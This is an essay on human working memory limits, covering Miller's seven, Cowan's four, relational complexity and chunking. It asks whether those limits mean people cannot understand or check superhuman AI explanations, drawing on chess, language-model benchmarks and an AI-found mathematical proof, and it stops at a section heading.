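# Human working memory limits and whether people can understand superhuman AI

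## What Miller's seven and Cowan's four measure

People can keep only a few separate items in mind at once. Some writers on artificial intelligence infer from this that people will be unable to follow the explanations of a superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If they are right, that is a problem for scalable oversight, the methods by which people supervise AI whose work they could not produce or fully evaluate unaided. Whether the inference holds depends first on what psychologists measured when they estimated this limit.

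Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reviewed experiments in which people could repeat about seven items from a list they had just heard. Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviewed a much larger body of work and argued for a limit of three to five items. Miller did not really believe the limit was seven, so the two papers disagree less than they appear to.

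Miller and Cowan were both writing about working memory, the small store of information that a person keeps active while thinking, such as the figure carried over in a sum or the start of a sentence they are still hearing or reading. Older texts use the term short-term memory, mostly where the task is to hold a list and repeat it. Psychologists count what the store holds in chunks. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to treat as one item, so its size depends on the person. Cowan's example is the string FBICBSIBMIRS, which is twelve items to someone who sees only letters but four to an American who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS. He defines a chunk as a group of elements that are strongly associated with one another in long-term memory and much more weakly associated with whatever else the person is holding at the time.

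### Miller's two sevens

Miller's review covers two kinds of experiment that happen to produce similar numbers. In one, called absolute judgment, a listener hears a single tone from a set learned beforehand and has to identify it by number. Pollack did this with tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second. Listeners never confused tones in sets of two or three and seldom did in sets of four. With five or more they often went wrong, and with fourteen they made many mistakes.

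Miller expressed such results in bits. One bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives, so picking one of N such alternatives takes log₂N bits. Identifying one of fourteen tones therefore takes 3.8 bits. But listeners' answers never conveyed more than about 2.5 bits, no matter how many tones Pollack used. Since 2^2.5 is a little under six, a listener can sort pitches into about six classes without error. The limits for other single quantities were similar: 2.3 bits for loudness, 1.9 for the saltiness of a solution, and 3.25 for the position of a pointer on a line. The average over all the results Miller could find was 2.6 bits, which he calculated as about 6.5 categories. The limit applies to one quantity at a time. When Pollack and a colleague varied six properties of a tone together, listeners transmitted 7.2 bits, enough to tell about 150 sounds apart,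 which helps explain how people can recognise several hundred faces.

The other kind of experiment measures memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat in order after one presentation. For decimal digits it is about seven. Miller admits that he first took the two sevens for one limit, and he derived a prediction from that idea. A decimal digit carries 3.3 bits, so seven of them carry 23 bits. If memory span were limited to 23 bits, people should be able to repeat 23 binary digits but only two or three words drawn from a list of a thousand, since each word carries about 10 bits.

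Hayes found that immediate memory span was about nine for binary digits and about five for words. Nine binary digits hold 9 bits and five words hold about 50, so the information in the span varied more than fivefold while the number of items varied less than twofold. Miller concluded that the amount of information limits absolute judgment, while the number of chunks limits immediate memory. He thought it was probably "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" that both limits are near seven, though people quote the number as a constant of the mind.

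### Recoding

Miller did care about recoding, the regrouping of many elements into fewer, richer chunks. If the span is a fixed number of chunks, a person can remember more by putting more into each. Someone learning Morse code first hears every dot and dash separately, and later hears letters, then words, then whole phrases.

Miller's example is a string of 18 binary digits, 101000100111001110, far more than anyone he knew of could repeat after one presentation. Split into threes, it becomes 101 000 100 111 001 110. Each group is a binary number whose places are worth 4, 2 and 1, so 101 is 4 + 0 + 1 = 5, and the whole string becomes 504716. Six digits fit easily within the span, and anyone who remembers them and knows the rule can write out all 18 original digits.

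Sidney Smith tested this on 20 people, whose initial spans were nine binary digits and seven octal digits (0 to 7, each standing for three binary digits). If translating took no effort, people who could recall seven octal digits should be able to recall 21 binary digits by grouping them in threes. Smith taught each person one recoding scheme, in twos, threes, fours or fives, and gave them five or ten minutes to study it. Every scheme lengthened the binary span, but by less than expected, and the shortfall grew with the size of the groups. Miller's explanation is that the translation has to be almost automatic, because a person still working out one group loses part of the next.

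So Smith drilled himself until the recoding was automatic. His span for octal digits was 12. Recoding binary digits in threes, he reached 36, which is 12 × 3, and in fours and fives he reached about 40. The experiment had only one subject, but it shows as well as any since that practice can increase how much a person holds without increasing the number of chunks. Smith's span in binary digits rose fourfold, while his span in chunks did not grow.

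### From seven to four

Recoding also makes the figure of seven suspect. If people can group items on purpose, they may also do so without reporting it in an ordinary digit test, so seven digits could be stored as four chunks. Silent rehearsal inflates the figure too. In Cowan's example, a person recalls eight items by silently repeating five of them in a loop of about two seconds while holding the other three in attention. He calls a figure inflated this way a compound estimate. For a pure estimate, each item must remain a separate chunk and nothing outside the limited store can help with recall.

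Cowan lists four kinds of condition under which he thinks this holds:

1. The experimenter presents too much at once for rehearsal or grouping. Sperling flashed arrays of letters for about a twentieth of a second, and people could report about four whatever the size of the array.
2. The experimenter blocks the tricks directly, for instance by having people repeat one meaningless word aloud throughout.
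3. Performance breaks at a certain number. People can count up to about four objects at a glance, and beyond that they become markedly slower or less accurate.
4. The limit leaves an indirect trace, as when people naming all the fruits they can think of produce them in bursts of about four.

In an experiment that Cowan and colleagues published in 1999, adults played a computer game in which they matched pictures with rhyming names, while headphones played lists of digits that they were supposed to ignore. Sixteen times in a session, the game vanished just after a list had ended, and the players had to type in the digits, which they had had no reason to rehearse or group. On average, the 35 adults put 3.51 digits in the right place, compared with 5.43 when they had listened on purpose. The stronger evidence for a fixed capacity is that the score for ignored lists stayed at about 3.5 whether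 the list was long or short, whereas the score for attended lists rose with length. Individual adults ranged from about two to almost six, and first-grade children averaged 2.34.

In these figures, a digit counts as correct only if it is in its proper position. When Cowan's team gave credit for any correct digit in any order, adults scored more than 90 percent on lists of four to six, and the flat line disappeared. Guessing explains part of this result, since no digit occurred twice in a list. Cowan concedes that the limited store cannot simply be holding the items.

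### Slots, resources and bindings

The main dispute since then is whether "about four" is a number of slots. On one view, working memory has a few slots, each of which holds one object or none. On the other, it is a continuous resource that people divide among everything they are trying to hold, so each item gets less as the number of items rises. Someone who looks at eight things would then retain a little about all eight and nothing exact about any.

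The slot view draws on experiments such as Luck and Vogel's, which Cowan reports. They showed people between one and twelve coloured squares for a tenth of a second, then a blank, then a second display in which one square might have a different colour. People spotted changes almost perfectly with up to three squares, slightly less well with four, and much worse beyond that. In another version, the objects were bars that could differ in size, orientation, colour and whether they had a gap. People retained all four features as easily as one, so capacity seemed to depend on the number of objects rather than the number of features.

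A resource theory can also explain the first of these results. A person may miss a change because the square never had a slot or because their memory of it was too coarse to reveal the difference, and a same-or-different answer can't distinguish the two. A finer test asks people to reproduce the remembered colour on a continuous scale. Slot theories predict a mix of good answers and blind guesses once the slots are full, while resource theories predict that answers become gradually less accurate as the number of squares increases.

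Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, shifted the question from items to the links between them. People studied word lists of different lengths and then had to identify a randomly chosen word from the list. They made more errors on longer lists, but they mostly chose other words from the same list and rarely chose words from outside it, so they knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one was. Oberauer analysed the answers with two models, one assuming all-or-nothing memory states and one assuming continuous strength, and concluded that longer lists impair memory for the bindings but not for the words themselves. This fits the oddity in Cowan's scoring fairly well. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed Oberauer's data and did find a limit on words, in the experiment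 that reused the same few words across trials and required people to remember which of them belonged to the current trial.

None of this is settled. Uittenhove and Vergauwe (2019), in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, tested another long-standing idea, that time sets the limit because people can keep active only as much as they can cycle through in a short, constant window. In 2024, *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* described growing agreement that attention sets the limit, and continuing debate about how to define and measure it. The most widely shared position is something of a hybrid, in which a general attentional resource can activate only a finite number of chunks.

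The choice between these views matters less for understanding than one might expect. If the resource view is right, there is no fixed limit of four items, but a person who tries to hold eight parts of an argument in mind holds each of them vaguely. If Oberauer is right, the limit applies to relations between items, and following an explanation is more like keeping track of relations than remembering a list of digits.

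### Ten bits per second

A separate line of work measures speed instead of storage. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whereas the senses take in about a billion. Their first example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

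Each character counts as only one bit because English is so predictable that each new letter adds little information. Typists who have to copy random characters slow down drastically. Perception alone gives a similar rate. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded first inspects it for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the champion takes in about 65 bits, or 11.8 bits per second.

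*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the calculation deliberately counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so pressing a different key counts but pressing the same key harder does not. The figure also varies by task. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects. For someone trying to follow an explanation, the reading figure is surely more relevant than the famous one. Xie and Alanwar (2026) collect estimates of this kind in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* and treat them as accurate to within about an order of magnitude.

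The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had ignored the unconscious signals that the body uses to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate for the brain as a whole. But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, which include deliberate reasoning. He and Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025, titled "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". A rate of 10 bits per second determines how long an explanation takes, but it doesn't limit the total content. An eight-hour day at that rate comes to 288,000 bits, and an explanation can take more than one day.

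### What the first premise may claim

The argument about AI begins from the premise (P1) that people can hold about four chunks in working memory at once. This is well supported as an average for adults in tightly controlled tasks, provided that "about" covers individual differences from two to six and the premise isn't taken to mean that memory has literal slots.

Cowan's limit of four depends on which tasks he excludes, however. He excludes tasks in which the material stays in view, because people can then empty the store and fill it again. People reading an explanation on a page can do this, so they can get round the limit in a way that a memory test prevents. He also excludes tasks in which people must transform what they hold in memory, such as comparing each item in a stream with the one three places back, which is hard even though three is a small number. Actual thinking may therefore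 leave room for fewer than four items.

P1 also doesn't limit what a chunk contains. In Cowan's account, a person can combine only about four things into a new chunk on the spot, because all of them have to be in attention together, but the new chunk then takes up a single place and can become part of the next one. He sees no limit in principle to how far this can go, and he cites evidence that strong chess players have larger chunks than weaker players, not more of them. A safe version of P1 is that a person has about four separate things in attention at once, perhaps fewer while working on them, and that each can be as large as the person's learning has made it.

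## The argument from limited memory to AI that people cannot understand

A limit of about four chunks is a fact about people, and it takes several more steps to reach a conclusion about superhuman AI, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at the task in question. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

- P1: People can hold about four chunks in working memory at once.
- P2: To understand an explanation, a person must hold all of its interdependent parts at once.
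- P3: Some explanations from superhuman AI have more interdependent parts than that, and nobody can recode them into fewer.
- P4: A person can check a result only by understanding it.

P1 to P3 yield the first conclusion, that people cannot understand some of what such an AI would explain to them. Adding P4 yields the second conclusion, that they cannot check it either. Understanding here means grasping why a result holds, well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere. Checking means establishing that the result is correct, with or without knowing why, so P4 could be false even if the first conclusion is true.

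Few authors state every premise. They tend to give the memory figure and one of the conclusions, and P2 in particular usually goes unsaid.

### Four or five chunks, seven items and a trillion

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom includes storage in a list of ten advantages of digital minds, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Human working memory holds "some four or five chunks", and Bostrom expects that machines could have larger working memories, though he warns that comparing the human figure directly with a computer's RAM would be misleading. Larger working memories might let machines grasp intuitively what people "can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation". This implies that people can still handle these things, though slowly, so Bostrom has not asserted P3, let alone P4.

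In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) contrasts the seven items in people's short-term memory with a machine that can remember a trillion, whose capacity would look infinite to us. Replacing seven with four would hardly change this contrast. But the seven are chunks that a person is attending to, while the trillion are items in storage, for which the human counterpart is long-term memory or a library.

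However, Yampolskiy's main arguments don't depend on the memory figure. In his terms, a decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both "100% accurate" and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human can completely understand a 100% accurate explanation of it. He argues that advanced AI will make decisions of both kinds.

His example is a neural network (a program that works by learned numerical weights) that uses 100 features of an applicant to decide on a loan. The network could report all the features and weights, but that would be of little use to anyone. It could instead name only the one or two most important features, but that explanation would be inaccurate because the others contributed too. A decision based on the top two alone might have been different.

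By this standard, explanations between people fail as well. A loan officer who says a loan was refused because of the applicant's debts leaves out nearly everything that went on in the officer's head. Yampolskiy accepts this, noting that people can't explain how they recognise faces and often make up reasons for their actions afterwards. He takes it as support for a limit on all sufficiently complex intelligences. But then the limit doesn't distinguish AI from human colleagues, whom people can still question and correct. An applicant who is told that the bank would have approved the loan if the debts had been a third lower learns something true and useful, even without knowing how the other 98 features affected the decision.

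A partial explanation can leave out important information. If one of the 98 omitted features is a proxy for the applicant's race, an explanation that covers only the top two omits what a regulator needs to know. The danger comes from who chooses what to leave out, and a larger human memory would only partly reduce it.

### Compression and automata

Yampolskiy also offers a mathematical argument. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the complete model while keeping all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, which shortens a file so that the original can be recovered exactly. Any decision, together with the data and the model behind it, can be written as a string of bits. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter strings, so no lossless method can shorten every string. Some decisions would therefore have no explanation shorter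 than the model itself. An AI could restrict itself to decisions it can explain, but Yampolskiy objects that it would then not be making the best ones.

The counting is correct, and it also shows that fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more, so almost all strings are practically incompressible. Yet most text people write compresses well. English carries only about one bit per character, as in the calculation for the typist, whereas random characters from 26 letters and a space would carry 4.75. The strings people care about are a tiny, highly patterned minority. Yampolskiy would need to show that the decisions people care about are among the incompressible strings, and a counting argument can't show that.

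Something short isn't necessarily understandable either. A compressed file of a novel is shorter than the novel, but nobody can read it. An explanation also doesn't have to reproduce the model. In Yampolskiy's own chess example, a program justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in 12 moves. This proves the decision correct without describing any of the program's weights.

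Yampolskiy's comparison with automata, which are abstract models of computers, has a similar gap. A finite-state automaton has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, so it can't tell whether an arbitrarily long run of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets. A pushdown automaton can, because it can store symbols on a stack, but it can't recognise some patterns that stronger machines can. Yampolskiy suggests that people will similarly fail to comprehend some explanations from a superintelligence. But the theorems about these automata concern inputs of unlimited length and machines with no external storage. People can write on paper, and Yampolskiy concedes that with infinite time they would belong to the same class as the superintelligence, so the comparison is only an analogy about speed and size. Other theorems show that a weak judge can check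 the answers of a much stronger machine.

### How many parts people can relate at once

The best evidence for P2 comes from psychologists who measured relations instead of items. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) define the complexity of a mental step as the number of interacting variables that a person must represent at the same time. For example, if the choice of a restaurant depends only on money, two variables are involved. If the importance of the occasion changes how much money matters, there are three. If hunger also matters, but only for people who are not really poor, there are four. They estimate that people can process at most roughly one such four-way relation at a time.

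Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* with 30 academic staff and graduate students who were used to interpreting such data. Participants completed sentences describing bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics. In a two-way interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, with a stronger preference for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. A three-way interaction adds a variable that changes this difference, such as whether the cakes have icing. Each variable had only two values. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters compared a pair of two-way problems with one three-way problem, with eight bars in each case.

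Participants were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a news report on the study, quotes one participant as saying, "I kept losing information."

The participants had the graphs to work from, so keeping material in view doesn't always get people round the limit, which supports P2. But Halford's team chose interactions because nobody can interpret them by looking at a few of the variables at a time. The experiment shows what happens when people can't split the material into parts, but we can't infer from it how many explanations are like that.

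Other papers have used the number without this condition. *An alternative to the black box*, on interpretable strategies for scheduling jobs, limits its decision trees to three variables past the first because people can supposedly process only problems with up to four. But a decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the current job is late, and a reader can follow one branch at a time. Short trees are surely easier to read, though not because of the four-variable limit.

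An experiment closer to AI explanations varied the size of the model that people saw. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 1,250 people to estimate New York apartment prices. Most had help from a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some of them saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, while a control group had no model. Every version of the model gave the same or nearly the same predictions for the test apartments, so any difference in results between versions came from the presentation.

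People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict, and people who saw the formula with eight were worst, so more features did make the model harder to understand. But people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model's good predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Seeing a formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. People who could see this in the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave similar results.

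Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload. In a later experiment they added a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

This supports P2 less than it seems to, because the features in the eight-feature formula don't interact. Each adds its own amount to the price, so anyone with a calculator could work through them in turn. The formula probably overloaded people's patience and attention, and a single sentence was enough to redirect their attention.

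### Taking the parts one at a time

People often follow an argument one part after another, and this is the main objection to P2. Someone adding 79 and 86 in their head works out 9 + 6, keeps the carried 1, and moves on to the tens. Halford and colleagues account for this by measuring a task's complexity by its most complex step, under the least demanding strategy available to people. Counting the peas in a box therefore takes many steps but never much capacity. They call splitting a task into steps segmentation. The other way to reduce the load is conceptual chunking, their term for recoding several related variables into one, but a person can't see the relations inside the chunk while using it.

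P2 is therefore false as a general claim, though a person must still hold in mind together all the parts of any single step that nobody can split further. Some material is hard to split. English speakers struggle with "The boy the girl the man saw met slept" because they have to work out who saw, who met and who slept all at once. Another example is the puzzle "If five days after the day before yesterday is Friday, what day is tomorrow?" Most people find it maddening because they have to relate several days to one another before they can see where to begin.

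But the puzzle becomes easy when somebody else splits it into steps. Five days before Friday is Sunday. If Sunday was the day before yesterday, today is Tuesday and tomorrow is Wednesday. Much of the load was in finding these steps, which a good explainer can do for the listener. An AI that explains its work could presumably do the same.

A person can follow every step of a long proof and still not understand why the theorem is true. So P2 keeps some force for the overall structure of an argument, where the reader needs to see how the main parts depend on one another. P3 then has to be the claim that some explanations can be neither split nor recoded into a structure that fits in working memory. Neither Bostrom nor Yampolskiy gives an example of such an explanation.

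### Machines lose track too

The contrast between four chunks and a trillion items also assumes that machines can use everything they store. Language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants, have a context window, the text they can use at one time, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues against calling the context window working memory, because a model can look back at its input at any time, unlike a person in a memory test.

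Even so, the models make errors that look human. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave 15 models a version of the look-back task that Cowan left out of his count. The models had to report whether each letter matched the one N places earlier, and all the letters stayed in the input. Their median score, on a scale where 0 is chance, fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.52 at N = 6. At N = 2, they wrongly reported a match for 79 percent of letters that had appeared one place too near or too far, but for only 4 percent of other non-matching letters. Gong could read the position of the matching letter from the models' internal activity almost perfectly, even on many trials that they got wrong. The models therefore had the information, but competing letters interfered with its use, rather like the binding errors that Oberauer found in people.

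These were fairly small models, but interference affects large ones as well. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models long streams of updates to 46 variables and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as old values accumulated. Larger models resisted interference better, but a longer context window made no significant difference, which is evidence against using storage as the measure of a machine's working memory.

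Tasks that require combining items are harder still. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026) applied Halford's measure to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT 5.2. On number puzzles, performance dropped by 45 percent as the number of values to combine rose from three to nine, and extra computing time didn't remove the decline. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. These models did well when each update set a variable to a stated value. When updates depended on current values, such as adding 5 to x or swapping x and y, accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

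AI agents, which carry out work in many steps, fail in similar ways on long tasks. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), agents more often missed explicit instructions as their context grew, and one stopped after 100 items of a catalogue as if there were no more.

All this weakens the comparison, because a system that can take in a whole library may still be unable to relate everything in it. But the comparison still has some force, because the machines' limits are much higher than ours on some of the same tasks. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) had 48 people read short stories in which characters moved objects around, then asked them where one object was. People were right 87.2 percent of the time with one object in one place, but only 65.0 percent with three objects and three places. Two models of about 70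 billion parameters, already old by 2026, stayed near 100 percent throughout. The readers had only 40 seconds per story, so time pressure may explain part of the gap. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that seven models made no errors on calculations with up to 12 parallel branches and collapsed only between 20 and 30, a limit far below a trillion but well above four.

Engineers can also change a machine's limits. In the state-tracking study, small recurrent models, which keep a running summary as they read, learned from sequences of at most 256 updates and then handled 64,000 without error on three of the four kinds of problem. Standard transformers failed on longer sequences. Nobody can redesign a person's working memory in this way, so P3 may become more plausible as AI improves, even though current models lose track of things too.

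## How people understand things too large to hold in mind at once

According to P3, some explanations from superhuman AI have too many interdependent parts to hold in mind at once, and nobody can recode them into fewer parts. The second claim is the doubtful one, because people understand plenty of things with more than four parts. Whether P3 is true therefore depends on how far recoding can go and how long it takes.

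### What practice does to a chunk

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave a master, a strong club player and a beginner five seconds to look at a position of about 25 pieces from a real game, then asked them to set it up from memory. The master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, playing strength made no difference, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon reasoned that if a master recalls 20 pieces and has room in memory for about five chunks, each chunk must contain four or five pieces.

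Chase and Simon tested only three players, and later experiments changed some of the details. Strong players are still slightly better at recalling random boards, and in some tests masters recalled only about three chunks, the largest containing up to 15 pieces. That number of chunks fits a limit of four better than Chase and Simon's figure did.

A student named Steve Faloon raised his digit span from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of laboratory practice, according to *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980). Anders Ericsson, one of the psychologists who ran the experiment, recalls in Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* that Faloon was about as typical an undergraduate as they could have hoped to find. Faloon was a keen runner, and he turned groups of digits into race times, so that 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a very fast mile. Later he collected the times into larger groups.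 *A Mnemonic System for Digit Span* reports no sign of a ceiling after 18 months. But when the experimenters switched him from digits to letters, his span fell back to about six.

Grouping digits into race times works the same way as Miller's trick of grouping binary digits into octal numbers. It can multiply what a person holds in mind by ten or more, but it is slow to learn and works only on material the person has practised.

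This is evidence both for and against P3. People who can't follow an explanation at first may understand it after a few years of work, just as Faloon's first session didn't show what he could do after 230 hours of practice. But chunks don't transfer between fields, and an AI that reasons in a new way may rely on chunks that no person has yet. *Draft/WIP*, a blog post on working memory as a bottleneck in research, argues that nobody can invent an idea with 30 moving parts until someone finds a way to see it as having fewer. People learning from an AI are better placed, because the idea already exists and they only need somebody, perhaps the AI, to present it in fewer parts.

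### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch would reject P3 however capable AI becomes. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he calls people universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be explained. He argues that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another one can, given enough time and storage, and so can a person with a pencil and enough paper. A superhuman mind could then surpass a human one only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with notation and machines. Deutsch regards the claim that a superior mind could have some further quality, because of which we could never understand its explanations, as no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

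This argument is weakest in its step from computing to understanding. A clerk could work through a chess program by hand, one instruction at a time, and arrive at the right move without knowing why it was right. Universality shows that a person with enough paper could run whatever program does the understanding, but it's much less clear that the person would then understand anything.

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument puts no limit on how long understanding might take. Computers have solved all of the roughly 424 trillion legal chess positions with exactly seven pieces, but a person who looked at one solution a second, day and night, would need about 13 million years to see them all. Writing things down also helps people store more information, but does less to increase how many things they can relate at once. P3 is only worth arguing about with a time limit: there are explanations that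 nobody can recode within a lifetime, or before the decision that depends on them. Deutsch's argument does not refute this version.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess programs have long been far stronger than any person, so chess provides some evidence about whether people can learn from them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which mastered chess only by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns that might correspond to concepts, and kept those that another copy of the program could learn from examples and that seemed absent from human games.

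Four grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to a second set, and then tried a third set. Their scores rose from 0 to 42 percent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42, and 38 to 44.

That is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles, and the percentages fit tests of 12 or 16 puzzles, so the last of the four improved by a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no control group, and some of the gain may have come from getting used to the kind of puzzle. They had also selected concepts that could be taught to a machine, so the experiment shows that people can learn some superhuman chess knowledge, but not how much. Understanding, in the sense used here, also includes being able to explain why a move is good, which choosing AlphaZero's move more often doesn't show.

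There are signs that the part people have not learned could be large. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different program of grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent. The program therefore moves away from the concepts people already have, though the AlphaZero study suggests that people can sometimes learn the concepts it moves towards.

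### Wins that nobody can summarise

Chess endgames are harder to dismiss as evidence. Computers solve them by working backwards from every checkmate until they have recorded the result of perfect play from every position with a given set of pieces. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) lists the longest wins found this way as 115 moves with five pieces, 262 with six and 549 with seven. The work on eight pieces is unfinished, but the longest win found so far takes 584 moves just to reach the capture or promotion that settles the game.

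In *1. L. Stiller, 1991*, the chess writer Tim Krabbé wrote that a grandmaster would be no better at one such computed win than someone who learned the game yesterday. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes an informal test of this. Garry Kasparov and other strong players saw two positions from a computed win, twelve moves apart, and had to say which came first. Kasparov burst out laughing because the two looked equally obscure. A player who understood the winning plan would at least know which position was closer to the win.

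These wins come closer to P3 than anything in Bostrom or Yampolskiy. Like the compressed novel, they also show that a short description isn't enough. The rules of chess and the instruction to work backwards from checkmate fit on a page or two and determine every entry in the tables. Anyone can understand why the tables are right, but nobody has a description of intermediate length, with a handful of aims such as "drive the king to this corner", that would let a player see what the moves are leading to.

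Still, nobody has ruled out such a description. People built the tables to give correct moves, and few have tried to turn the longest wins into advice, though such attempts have sometimes worked. For more than a century, chess experts believed that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops from a certain defensive position, until the tables showed that the bishops generally win. The win can take 78 moves, which is still far fewer than 549. *A Database as a Second* describes how the grandmaster Jan Timman, facing this ending after an adjournment in 1992, prepared from published computer analysis and beat Jonathan Speelman.

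### A proof in a few pages

Mathematics gives a better test, because mathematicians do try hard to recode what they are given. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős showed in 1946 that a scaled square grid gives slightly more than n pairs, and conjectured that the number of pairs is at most n to a power that approaches 1 as n grows. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

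OpenAI announced the disproof of the unit distance conjecture on 20 May. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* that Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a digested version of the proof the same day, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. One of the nine authors, Daniel Litt, had begun earlier, because OpenAI had asked him to check the proof before the announcement and he had then spent a weekend on variants of it. Even so, digesting the proof within days was very quick for a problem open since 1946.

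The digested proof has roughly three parts:

1. A piece of geometry. Take a lattice, which is a regular grid of points, in a space with f complex coordinates. Suppose it contains many "steps", points whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Adding a step to a lattice point moves it by one unit in each coordinate. So if one takes all the lattice points in a bounded region and keeps only one coordinate of each, the result is a set of points in the plane with many unit distances.
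2. A supply of steps. A counting argument in number theory shows that certain number systems contain enough of them.
3. A supply of number systems. Known theorems provide an endless sequence of suitable systems, with f growing without limit.

The set then has at most A^f points and, up to a factor of two, at least B^f unit distances, where A and B stay the same as f grows. The exponent is about log B / log A, which is above 1 if B is larger than A. If there are at least u^f steps, this comes down to u > 36v/π, where v bounds how skewed the lattice is. The new proof changes the number system while keeping the primes fixed, whereas Erdős used more and more primes in a single number system.

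At this level the proof fits within four chunks, but only for somebody who has already learned them. The third part rests on a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich that specialists can use as a single item but that takes a good deal of study to learn. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine authors, writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Faloon met a similar limit, at a much simpler level, when he switched from digits to letters.

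A proof of the same theorem is much longer when every step has to be explicit. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a system that translates research papers into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The system's version of the disproof is 14,831 lines long, compared with the few pages of the digest, and still assumes two earlier results. An independent version that makes the same assumptions is roughly 33,000 lines long. The number of lines can therefore vary a lot without the idea changing.

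People also improved the proof as they recoded it. The model had used several primes, but Will Sawin saw that one was enough, and Alon and colleagues call the model's version "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect. Their own simplified example gave an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that within a week Sawin had an explicit exponent of about 1.014. People could work with the recoded proof, which is a fair sign that they understood it.

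The unit distance proof is good evidence that some superhuman results can be recoded, but weak evidence that most of them can. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, generalise the known construction, and try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He thinks the full list would be fairly short because so many of the ingredients were already in the literature. He expects AI to find proofs soon that are harder to account for with a short list of hints. Victor Wang adds that the checking went smoothly partly because the argument was short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on a longer one.

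### Proofs that nobody reads

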